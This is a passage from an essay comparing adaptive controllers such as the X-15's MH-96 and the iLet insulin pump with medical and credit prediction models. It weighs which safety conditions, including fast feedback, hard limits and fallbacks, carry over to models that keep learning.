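They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller. Its main improvement is in how it handles errors it cannot correct. If a tail surface is already at its limit, the plane will not respond as expected, and a naive rule will keep adjusting its settings. The newer rule calculates how much of the error comes from the limit and learns only from the rest. With this controller, the plane recovered and completed the flight in the same simulation.

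Dydek and colleagues conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with today's methods, but this claim is too strong. The 80% loss is an assumption, and Barshi and colleagues describe an intermittent electrical fault that also corrupted the instruments. The simulation replaced the pilot with a simple controller, so it could not test how a confused pilot would have responded.

More recent simulations support the narrower point about limits. In *Flight Envelope Protection for a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Using Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2026), a common adaptive design became unstable under tight limits on its control inputs. A non-adaptive controller stayed stable but missed the target, while an adaptive design that allowed for the limits stayed stable and reached it. As with the lung transplant model, a bad learning rule can be worse than no learning. *Adaptive Flight Control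 in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) also found that an adaptive design that allows for such limits can outperform a fixed one in a simulated F-16.

### Which conditions carry over

The iLet and the MH-96 had several advantages that most diagnostic and credit models lack.

| Condition | iLet | MH-96 | Cancer classifier | Credit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast measurement of the result | Every five minutes | Continuous, but sometimes masked | Often months, after a biopsy or follow-up | About a year, for accepted applicants only |
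| Few adjustable quantities | Three kinds of dose | Three gains | Often millions of weights | About 20 in a simple model |
| Hard limits | On every dose | On gains and tail movement | Possible on changes to the model | Possible on changes to the model and on loan size |
| Adapts to one case | One patient | One aircraft | A population | A population |
| Safe fallback | Finger-prick readings or injections | Fixed gains, once the pilot disengaged it | A doctor alone, or an earlier version | An earlier version |

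Fast feedback is not enough. The MH-96 had the fastest measurement, but it measured a sign of trouble that could disappear just when the trouble was worst. The iLet measures almost exactly what it controls, and it can account for its own effect because it has a record of every unit of insulin it has commanded. A ward deterioration model often has outcomes within a day, but usually lacks a full record of what staff did after an alert.

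The iLet's mistakes also tend to be easy to detect. If it gives too little insulin, the next few glucose readings will be high. By contrast, a lender never finds out which applicants its credit model wrongly refused, and a cancer classifier's missed cancers may go undetected until the patient has symptoms.

When a device adapts to one person, a bad update can harm only that person. This also avoids fitting a minority of patients to the majority's data. Each pump has to learn from a small amount of data, but this is feasible because it has little to learn. An imaging network could not safely relearn millions of weights from one patient's scans, and most patients never have enough confirmed diagnoses to learn from.

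Hard limits are more difficult to define for a classifier. A dose of 100 units is obviously dangerous, but "no cancer" is an ordinary answer that can be correct for one patient and fatally wrong for another. A useful limit must restrict how far the model may move from a tested version. Fallbacks are easier to provide, but somebody still has to notice the problem and switch to the fallback. Adams had less than half a minute to do so after the spin.

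Neither the stability proofs for adaptive controllers nor the X-15's failure applies directly to neural networks that read medical scans. Control engineers usually start with equations that describe how an aircraft moves or how insulin lowers glucose, and the controller only has to find a few unknown numbers. The proofs depend on those equations, and nobody has comparable ones for how disease appears in a scan. The X-15's failure also involved moving parts that could not keep up with their commands, which has no direct equivalent in a model that reads mammograms.

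Among the medical models here, a deterioration model that adjusts only its intercept, within hard limits set by the tested range, comes closest to meeting the conditions. It also has an obvious fallback, and its outcomes are known quickly. However, it would still learn from a whole population and be vulnerable to feedback loops.
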